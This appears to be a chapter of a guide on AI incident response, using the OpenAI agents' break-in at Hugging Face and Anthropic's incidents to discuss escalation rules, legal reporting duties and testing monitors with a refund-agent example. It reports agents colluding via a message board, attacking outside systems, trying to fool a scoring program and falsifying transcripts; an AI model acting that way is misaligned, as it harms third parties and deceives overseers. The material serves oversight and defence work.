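OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. Its monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, it was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered.

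On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have needed a conclusive reason to let it continue. They had none, since the alert was real and they had confirmed its cause.

It is less clear whether the rule would have applied. It covers the most serious alerts, and staff might have graded a port sweep during a hacking test as minor, or called it a false positive because they expected agents in that test to behave like hackers. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, which is due to include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. A sufficiently explicit list would have covered both the May observation and the June alert.

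False alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose an evaluation uses 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly gives its most serious grade to one harmless session in 1,000. Staff would receive 20 false alarms, which would take ten hours to clear at 30 minutes each. Researchers whose work stopped that often would soon ask for a narrower definition of a serious alert.

Decoys can produce warnings that are easier to trust. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires. Lee recommends fake credentials and fake package stores because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so nearly every alert from one is worth paging someone about.

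OpenAI is also restricting the network access of its research systems, isolating risky programs in virtual machines, and building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type. It plans to specify which teams must join the response to misbehaving models and who may pause or restart an activity. These rules address the failures in June and early July most directly, because staff had already found the message board but no rule required them to decide what to do about it. Many of the measures were unfinished when OpenAI described them in August.

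### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents started the message board they used in the attack about 60 hours before they first obtained private data from a Hugging Face server, and their reasoning was conspicuous. For example, METR quotes one agent that wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

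More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours, so the monitor would also have had many chances to catch one. If it had only a 5% chance of catching each agent, independently, it would have caught at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure could be lower, because a monitor that misses one agent is likely to miss others that run on the same model.

But OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the page, or how many harmless sessions the same settings would have flagged. OpenAI also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what the agents had done, and a monitor adjusted to a known incident should do well on that incident. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI published the monitor's results on other incidents and on ordinary evaluations.

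Paging staff might not have stopped the agents either. OpenAI received a correct alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and its staff left the evaluation running. The claim therefore depends on the 30-minute rule as much as on the monitor.

OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, when it gave the models the instructions and software from its Codex product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is some reassurance for customers, but it does not help with evaluations that need the safeguards off. In those evaluations, the only protections are isolation, monitoring and people who are willing to stop the test.

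### What outsiders could check

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, although METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. It also admits it considered how its wording might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

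The investigators' access to the agents' reasoning led to at least one finding that Hugging Face could not have made from its own evidence. Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. METR adds that it had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which are often unreliable.

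The investigators mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's side had hired it. So the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and why they let the evaluation continue, comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

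Forlini argues that if OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them is in doubt. Constellation Research also considers poor visibility the main problem in *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, and points out that a kill switch is useless if nobody knows when to press it. Both wrote before OpenAI published its report in August, which only partly supports them. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI could see little of what its agents were doing. But its staff did see the warning signs in May and June, as Sabin (2026) emphasised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and better visibility alone would not have changed their decisions.

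In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues that the incident was a familiar kind of operational failure, not a result about AI. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared service with network access, whereas designers of modern sandboxes expect that a program will eventually escape and plan for it.

He is right about the design, and stronger isolation might have prevented the breach without any new theory of AI behaviour. But under ordinary security practice, the July outage was treated as a product flaw. Recognising that the repair was not enough took knowledge of the models as well as the network, because it meant understanding that the agents were cooperating and would keep looking for another way out.

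Bruce Schneier asks on his blog why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Sabin reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

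Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some worked on falsifying their own transcripts.

The two kinds of incident call for different monitors. A program that reads an agent's reasoning has a good chance of noticing a plan to deceive a grader, but it could easily miss a model that believes it is attacking a simulated company, because the testers asked it to attack that company. An alert on any connection to an address outside the test would catch both, without anyone having to work out what the model believed.

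## Reporting incidents and meeting legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided when to publish their accounts of these incidents and what to include. Laws in the European Union, California and New York limit that discretion by requiring certain companies to keep records of how an AI system runs and to report its worst failures to an authority.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

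| Rule | Who | What | How soon | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Build in automatic logging | Before the system goes into use | No report | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Keep the logs they control | For at least six months | No report | The same dates |
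| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Monitor the system in use, following a written plan | Throughout its life | No report; the plan is part of the technical documentation | In practice, the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | In practice, the same dates |
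| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Report a serious incident | Immediately | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Report a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
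| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state's new AI office, DIGIT | 1 January 2027 |
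| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider of a system that talks to people | Tell them that it is an AI | At first contact | The user | 2 August 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Company responsible for personal data | Report a breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | May 2018 |

### Logs and reports for high-risk systems

Article 12 leaves most of the log's contents to the provider. The system must record events that help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor it in use. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

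*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, times and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight. The disputed blender refund supports this. A record that an employee had approved the payment would have been accurate, but an investigator also needed to know that her screen didn't list the kettle. The argument is only one reading of a duty that no authority has begun to enforce.

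The six-month minimum applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the refund agent's 180-day retention period would be slightly too short if the rule applied to it. The retailer would also have to decide whether the full conversations, which it deletes after 30 days, are among the logs it must keep.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

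The deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer takes nine days to tell the provider, the provider may have only six left. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

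The provider then investigates the incident, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer can still hold payments, since this doesn't alter the system. But before she changes the model version, the instructions or the documents, she should copy them and check that the authorities have been informed.

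### Why the dates are confusing

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved their start from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products to the dates in the table. The regulation postponed three sections of one chapter, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in another. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page therefore dates the reporting duty to 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. On the most natural reading, no provider has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027.

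The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use them before the first high-risk duties begin.

Systems already in use on the start date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to launch before the start date. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a system whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should keep the version records described earlier, since it may have to show what changed and when.

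### Developers of the most capable models

The postponement did not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional and that developers can show compliance in other ways.

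According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories also commit to securing their models and to giving users and outside developers a clear way to report incidents. These reporting channels matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

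In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the deadline for reporting under the code depended on which event started the five-day period. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the company's software store. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents were probably responsible, the report was due by 25 July, four days after the company told the public. It is debatable whether the first event was serious enough, and whether rules for models on the EU market cover an unreleased research model. The Commission also had no power to enforce these rules until 2 August.

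California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines. Three require actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or alters a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

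The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so probably only the clause on deception could apply. Some agents did falsify their transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking. But OpenAI could argue that the falsifications, which all looked like small trials, did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the definition applies, and if it decides that it doesn't, the state may never learn of the incident.

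New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the act's scope depends on the money and computing used for training, which are a poor guide to what an agent can do once it has tools. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A training threshold could easily miss such an incident.

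### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline is a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

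A company that missed these dates would break a public promise but not a law. Still, a competent auditor could find weaknesses before they lead to an incident report. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor might have noticed before June that no rule required staff to escalate unauthorised communication between agents.

### Which duties reach the refund agent

Even if some of the retailer's customers live in the EU, the AI Act's rules on logging, six-month retention, monitoring plans and serious incidents do not apply to the agent, because deciding refunds is not a listed high-risk use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to the retailer either, because it trains no frontier model. Its supplier may have duties under both, but a wrongful refund is not a critical safety incident. No rule in the table would require a report, even if the agent paid 300 wrongful refunds a day for a year.

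Some lighter duties do apply. The retailer built the agent around somebody else's model and runs it under its own name, so it is probably the agent's provider as well as its deployer. It must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. It may also have to mark the agent's replies as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. The amended Act also requires the retailer to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

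The data protection rule is the most urgent. If the retailer learns at 02:45 on a Saturday that the agent has given a customer's address to a stranger, it has until 02:45 on Tuesday to tell the authority, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the stranger is the customer's violent former partner, the risk is high and the retailer must also tell the customer without undue delay. The person on call at the weekend therefore needs to know how to reach whoever files the report.

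A small change to the product could trigger the stricter rules. If the retailer let the agent decide which customers may buy on credit, or used AI to rate the employees who approve refunds, that system would probably be classed as high-risk from December 2027.

The reporting duties in the table don't require the model's developer to warn the retailer about an incident unless it is a breach of personal data. The retailer should write a duty to warn into its contract, with a deadline and a 24-hour telephone number.

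### How incident databases collect cases

Public databases are meant to let operators learn from failures elsewhere. The AI Incident Database includes near misses and alleged harms. It accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies cases from news sources.

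The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the attack on Hugging Face. It has 12 reports: eight from news outlets, three from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one from outside researchers. The editors inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account. The entry lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, but one of the attached articles reports that the agents also compromised a customer of Modal, so a victim count based on that list would be too low.

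Relying on news coverage also skews which cases are recorded. Suppose chatbots at 1,000 companies each wrongly refuse a refund, and each case has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the news. Suppose also that agents from ten AI developers each break into another company, and each case has a 90% chance of reaching the news. A database built from the news would contain about one refusal and nine break-ins, although refusals were 100 times as common. If journalists became more interested in refunds the following year, the number of recorded refusals could rise even if the chatbots had improved.

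Some incidents never reach the news because the company does not know about them or does not disclose them. According to Matias and Zhang, developers found similar incidents at other firms soon after the Hugging Face attack, and nobody had previously discovered or disclosed them. METR documented 44 incidents in its Frontier Risk Report, with access to non-public information from four companies.

These databases are therefore useful for finding examples of failures but poor for estimating how often failures occur. The retailer could search them for ways that customer-service agents have failed and add any missing ones to its hazard analysis. It should not conclude from a small number of entries that refund agents are safe.

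### What a useful report contains

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. This requires comparable reports, but Sidhu and colleagues found that existing forms differ widely. The Commission's form focuses on identifying the product and leaves the definitive cause for the final report, while the OECD's form includes questions from the start about overreliance, misuse and failures in the data or the model.

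Even a simple field such as the end date can be ambiguous, because the Commission asks for it without defining it. In the invented refund fraud, the incident could have ended at 03:00, when the engineer held the payments; at 14:00, when developers corrected the fault; or the next day, when full service returned. A good report gives all three times and marks which are estimates.

| Item | Entry for the refund fraud |
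|---|---|
| Start | 02:30; the earliest case found so far, so an estimate |
| Detection | 02:45, by an automatic alert; the engineer confirmed it from five traces |
| End of harm | 03:00, when she held matching refunds |
| Correction | 14:00 |
| Systems involved | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and permission rules |
| Harm | 20 wrongful refunds, about 1,000 dollars; honest customers delayed by the hold |
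| Cause | The agent accepted customers' claims about warehouse inspections |
| Corrective action | The payment software now checks the warehouse's records |
| Still unknown | Whether the agent that handles exchanges accepted the same claim |

For a longer incident, the report should also list each earlier warning and what staff did about it. A form with a single detection date would have let OpenAI enter 20 July and omit the observations in May and June, from which other developers could learn the most.

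The company that files the report may not have all the facts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, note that records of agents' actions are spread across companies that don't share them, and they call for a common format for these records. They also warn that keeping every record becomes impractical for large deployments. The retailer can afford to keep its logs, but it still needs the developer to confirm which model version produced the answer.

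### Who should investigate

A company that reports on itself can leave out embarrassing details and may not recognise its own mistakes. OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack, but METR's remit did not cover everything. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents and wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

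METR's investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Transcripts of the incident alone are unlikely to show whether training had rewarded the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

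A legal requirement would go further than this proposal. The main argument for a requirement is that companies with something to hide are the least likely to invite investigators. Investigators who depend on an invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism, and METR admitted that it considered how its wording might discourage other companies. METR has an interest in the outcome because it would be an obvious candidate for the work it recommends, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

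Confidentiality is a serious objection to the access METR describes, which includes a developer's most valuable secrets and possibly its customers' conversations. Investigators could work on the developer's premises and machines and publish only their conclusions, though they might still remember a secret training method.

Liability is harder to deal with because victims may use an investigator's findings to sue, so a company's lawyers will advise staff to say little. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The facts in a report can still help a claimant, though. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file. US law gives stronger protection in aviation by keeping the National Transportation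 Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, while victims can still sue using other evidence. A similar rule for AI would probably make staff more candid with investigators.

The security objection is mostly about timing. If an investigator had published details of the flaw in OpenAI's software store in early July, other attackers could have used it before customers had installed a fix. The authority could receive the full report immediately. It could then publish a version without the dangerous details and release the rest later.

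There may also be too few qualified investigators. If investigating each of METR's 44 incidents took three people six weeks, the total would be 792 person-weeks, or about 15 years for one person. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this.

The EU's AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. It can order a company to keep data and give access to its systems, and it can appoint independent experts. These powers cover only systems that are part of very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The office may use these powers after an incident but isn't required to.

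On balance, the case for compulsory investigation is strong when a frontier developer's agents have broken into other companies' systems or deceived the people monitoring them. Such incidents are few enough to investigate properly, and every developer can learn from them. An outside investigation of the retailer's 20 wrongful refunds would cost far more than the 1,000 dollars lost, and a candid internal review would be enough.

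## Testing whether the controls work

An internal review of the refund fraud should also establish whether the retailer's controls would catch the next one. A week without alerts is poor evidence of that, because the dashboard would look the same if the agent had behaved well, few customers had used it, or the monitor had stopped receiving data.

For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no logs to check.

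After finding the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, and 62 from other contractor work. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Somebody could have found the fault much earlier by comparing the 378 deliberate attempts with the flags on record and noticing that there were no flags.

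### Five measurements

| Measurement | How the retailer can calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sessions the monitor read, divided by sessions on the developer's bill | The total leaves out a system nobody listed |
| Recall | Planted or independently discovered bad events that the monitor flagged, divided by all such events | The events are easier to catch than real ones |
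| Time to detect | From the first harmful event to the moment somebody recognises the incident | Undetected incidents do not count |
| Time to contain | From recognition to the last harmful event | The clock stops when somebody presses the switch, while payments continue |
| Completeness of reconstruction | Steps an investigator recovers from the logs, divided by steps that took place | Nobody knows the true number of steps in a real incident |

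To measure coverage, the total number of sessions must be counted outside the monitoring system. If the monitor counts only the sessions it receives, its measured coverage will be 100% even when half the traffic goes elsewhere. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were off, did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

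Recall is difficult to measure because the operator doesn't see the misses. If staff review only flagged sessions and find nine harmful ones, the monitor appears to have caught nine out of nine. Random audits can reveal missed failures if those failures are common. With 400 audits a day and a wrongful refund rate of 1%, staff would find about four wrongful refunds a day. But if ten sessions in a million are seriously harmful, the same 400 audits would find one harmful session about every 250 days.

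A single late discovery can sharply raise the average time to detect, even when the monitor has not become worse. Suppose the retailer detects four frauds after ten minutes each and misses a fifth. Its average is ten minutes. If it discovers the fifth after 30 days, the average rises to about six days. The retailer should therefore report each long delay separately and use the average only for routine cases.

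The time to contain depends on when the harm is considered over. OpenAI blocked all new runs of its ExploitGym test on 20 July 2026, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The time to contain was less than a day for the evaluation and nine days for the models.

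### How complete is a reconstruction?

Investigators can test how completely they reconstruct events from logs by comparing their results with a list of what actually happened. A tester at the retailer could carry out 40 steps across the agent, the order database and the payment service, and keep a list hidden from the investigator. If the investigator recovers 34 of the steps from the logs, the reconstruction is 85% complete, and the six missing steps show which records to improve.

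In a real incident there is no such list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

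Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. If each incident had an independent 47% chance of being found, the search would still find all four about 5% of the time. The search's designers also knew about the four incidents beforehand.

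The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic relies on automated monitoring to notice misbehaving models, yet overlooked the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The objection is fair for these evaluations, but it doesn't establish what share of misbehavior the monitors catch in ordinary internal work.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the operator sends harmless planted events through the live system and counts how many produce the right response. Security engineers have long tested other controls this way. *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*, an issue of the newsletter tl;dr sec, summarises a proposal by the security executive Phil Venables that companies should take a failed control as seriously as a breach, because a broken control looks the same as a working one until it is tested. *Force 4*, an essay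 on maintaining security controls, recommends using synthetic events to check that a control is both running and effective.

For the refund agent, a test could work as follows:

1. A tester picks a known kind of fraud and a random time, including nights and weekends, and records both in a sealed list.
2. She sends the claim through the ordinary chat window from a test customer's account. Any refund would go to an account the retailer owns.
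3. The software and the staff on call treat it as real.
4. Once they have held the payment, or a deadline has passed, she tells them it was a test and records the time of each step.

The agent may refuse the planted claim, which is a good sign about the agent but leaves the payment monitor untested because it has nothing to catch. The tester can instead insert a prepared refund request just after the model's output, so that everything downstream processes it normally.

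The test must not hide a real incident. If staff can recognise a planted event, they may respond faster than usual, or dismiss a real alert as another test. The retailer should hide the identifying mark from both the monitor and the staff, and remove planted events from its refund and fraud figures afterwards. One person also needs to know about each test and be able to cancel it if a real incident begins.

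Suppose the retailer plants 60 frauds over twelve weeks, with these results:

| Stage | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains the whole session | 60 | 100% |
| The monitor flags it | 60 | 100% |
| The paging system calls somebody | 60 | 100% |
| Somebody responds within 15 minutes | 54 | 90% |
| The right payment is on hold within 30 minutes | 51 | 85% |

The retailer could truthfully say that its monitor caught 60 out of 60, but one fraud in seven would have continued for more than half an hour. A better monitor would not help with any of the nine failures, because they all happened after the page.

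### What 60 out of 60 proves

The rule of three applies to a monitor's misses too. If the monitor catches all n planted events and the tests are independent, the exact 95% lower bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/n). For 60 events, that is

0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that recall is at least about 95%. A single miss lowers the bound noticeably, and proving a higher recall takes many more tests.

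| Result | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 60 of 60 | 95% |
| 59 of 60 | 92% |
| 57 of 60 | 88% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

The bound applies only to events like the planted ones, in the same proportions. If the 60 planted events consist of ten examples each of six kinds of fraud, the bound for any one kind is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. If all 60 are copies of one sentence, they are closer to one test than to 60 independent tests.

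New kinds of fraud can make real recall much lower than recall on planted frauds. Suppose half of next month's frauds use a method that nobody planted, and the monitor catches 20% of those. Even if it catches 95% of the rest, it will catch only 57.5% overall. The retailer should add each newly discovered fraud to the test set and ask people who did not build the monitor to invent others.

Engineers also have to set the number of tests in advance and count every one. If they repair the monitor after a miss and repeat the same events until all 60 succeed, the final score mainly shows that they repaired those cases. They need 60 new events for a new bound, and another set after any change that could affect the monitor, such as a new model version.

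Sixty tests in twelve weeks is five a week, so a failed sensor could go unnoticed for several days. Sending a simple artificial event every five minutes would reveal the failure much sooner. The event doesn't have to resemble real fraud, because it only tests whether data reaches the monitor and whether the monitor can raise a flag. The retailer needs both kinds of test, since a monitor can pass every simple test and still miss most frauds.

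### Testing against an opponent

Planted events don't test how a monitor handles a fraudster or a capable agent, who might adapt after being caught. Red-teaming tests this directly by having skilled people look for ways around a control. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

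Red-teaming results are hard to turn into a recall figure, because a clever attacker chooses the cases the monitor handles worst. But a single successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can evade the monitor. The scope of the exercise also matters. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, Anthropic corrected it to say that red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The exercise could therefore have missed a weakness in the path from that component to the staff on call.

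tl;dr sec describes Agent Egress Bench, a free set of 197 test cases in 18 categories for firewalls and similar tools placed between an agent and the network. The benchmark scores whether a tool contained the attack, whether it detected the attack, what evidence it kept and how often it raised false alarms. Separate scores are useful because a firewall can block an attack without alerting anybody, as OpenAI's did on 9 July.

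OpenAI now recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to keep trying to break their most important security rules, since production systems change so often. For example, the retailer could run an agent that tries every night to reach an unapproved address from the refund agent's container. The testing agent needs strict limits of its own. The July incident began with agents that OpenAI was using to test hacking ability.

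### Failure drills

Seeded tests check the controls while everything is running. A failure drill disables part of the system to see whether the rest responds as planned. Reliability engineers call this chaos engineering, and *Through the looking glass* argues for applying it to security.

| Drill | What should happen | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the payment log for a test group | An alert within five minutes, and a hold on refunds the software cannot log | Nobody monitors for silence |
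| Leave a page unanswered at 03:00 | The software holds matching refunds after 15 minutes and calls a second person | The automatic hold exists only in the procedure |
| Press the switch that suspends refunds | The last payment leaves within a minute | A queue keeps paying after the switch |
| Make the monitor's model unavailable | The agent continues to answer questions but cannot pay | The software treats "no answer" as "no problem" |
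| Call the cloud provider's emergency number | Somebody confirms the caller's identity and can find the right machines | The contract names a team that works office hours |

The first drill needs a way to detect missing data, such as comparing the log with the payment service's refund count. If the service counts 700 refunds in five minutes and the log contains none, the log has failed, even if its status light shows that it is working.

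Drills can harm customers, so the retailer should run them first on a copy of the system, then on 1% of sessions at a quiet hour. Before each drill, it should set the conditions for stopping and have an engineer ready to restore the service. Unannounced drills measure staff response better, but the retailer should announce the first one, because it will probably uncover faults that need fixing before anyone can respond.

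USENIX's sample targets for security controls are to detect critical attacks within five minutes, mitigate them within 30, and keep critical controls running 99.9% of the time. A control that meets the last target can still be down for 43 minutes a month. If failures occur at random, few attacks will coincide with them, but 43 minutes is enough for an intruder who can switch the monitor off. A monitor may also be running but catching nothing, so measuring its uptime does not replace measuring its recall, the share of attacks it catches.

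The retailer should record the results even when everything works, because a dated record of a drill is better evidence for an auditor than the procedure it tested. A speaker at Conf42 (2020), a reliability engineering conference, observed that every such experiment has compliance value.

### Measurements that can prove a safety case wrong

A company can collect dozens of measurements without knowing what to do when one gets worse. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led much of the work on the standard, has developed the idea further. Each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or no longer has enough support, even if nobody has been harmed.

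An indicator differs from an ordinary performance target because it is tied to a safety claim. "Average response time below two seconds" may be a sensible goal, but missing it does not show that the refund agent is unsafe unless a safety claim depends on it. An indicator also covers the assumptions behind a claim, which can fail long before an accident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a claim can stop being true during use when the software, the tools or people's behaviour change.

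The retailer could use these two indicators:

| | Spending limit | Fraud monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Early refunds never exceed 50,000 dollars a day | The monitor catches at least 95% of the known kinds of fraud |
| Measurement | Age of the running total that the monitor uses | Misses among the last 60 planted frauds |
| Breach | More than five minutes, even once | Seven or more |
| Response | Switch to the fallback and correct the delay | Lower the agent's refund limit and reopen the safety case |

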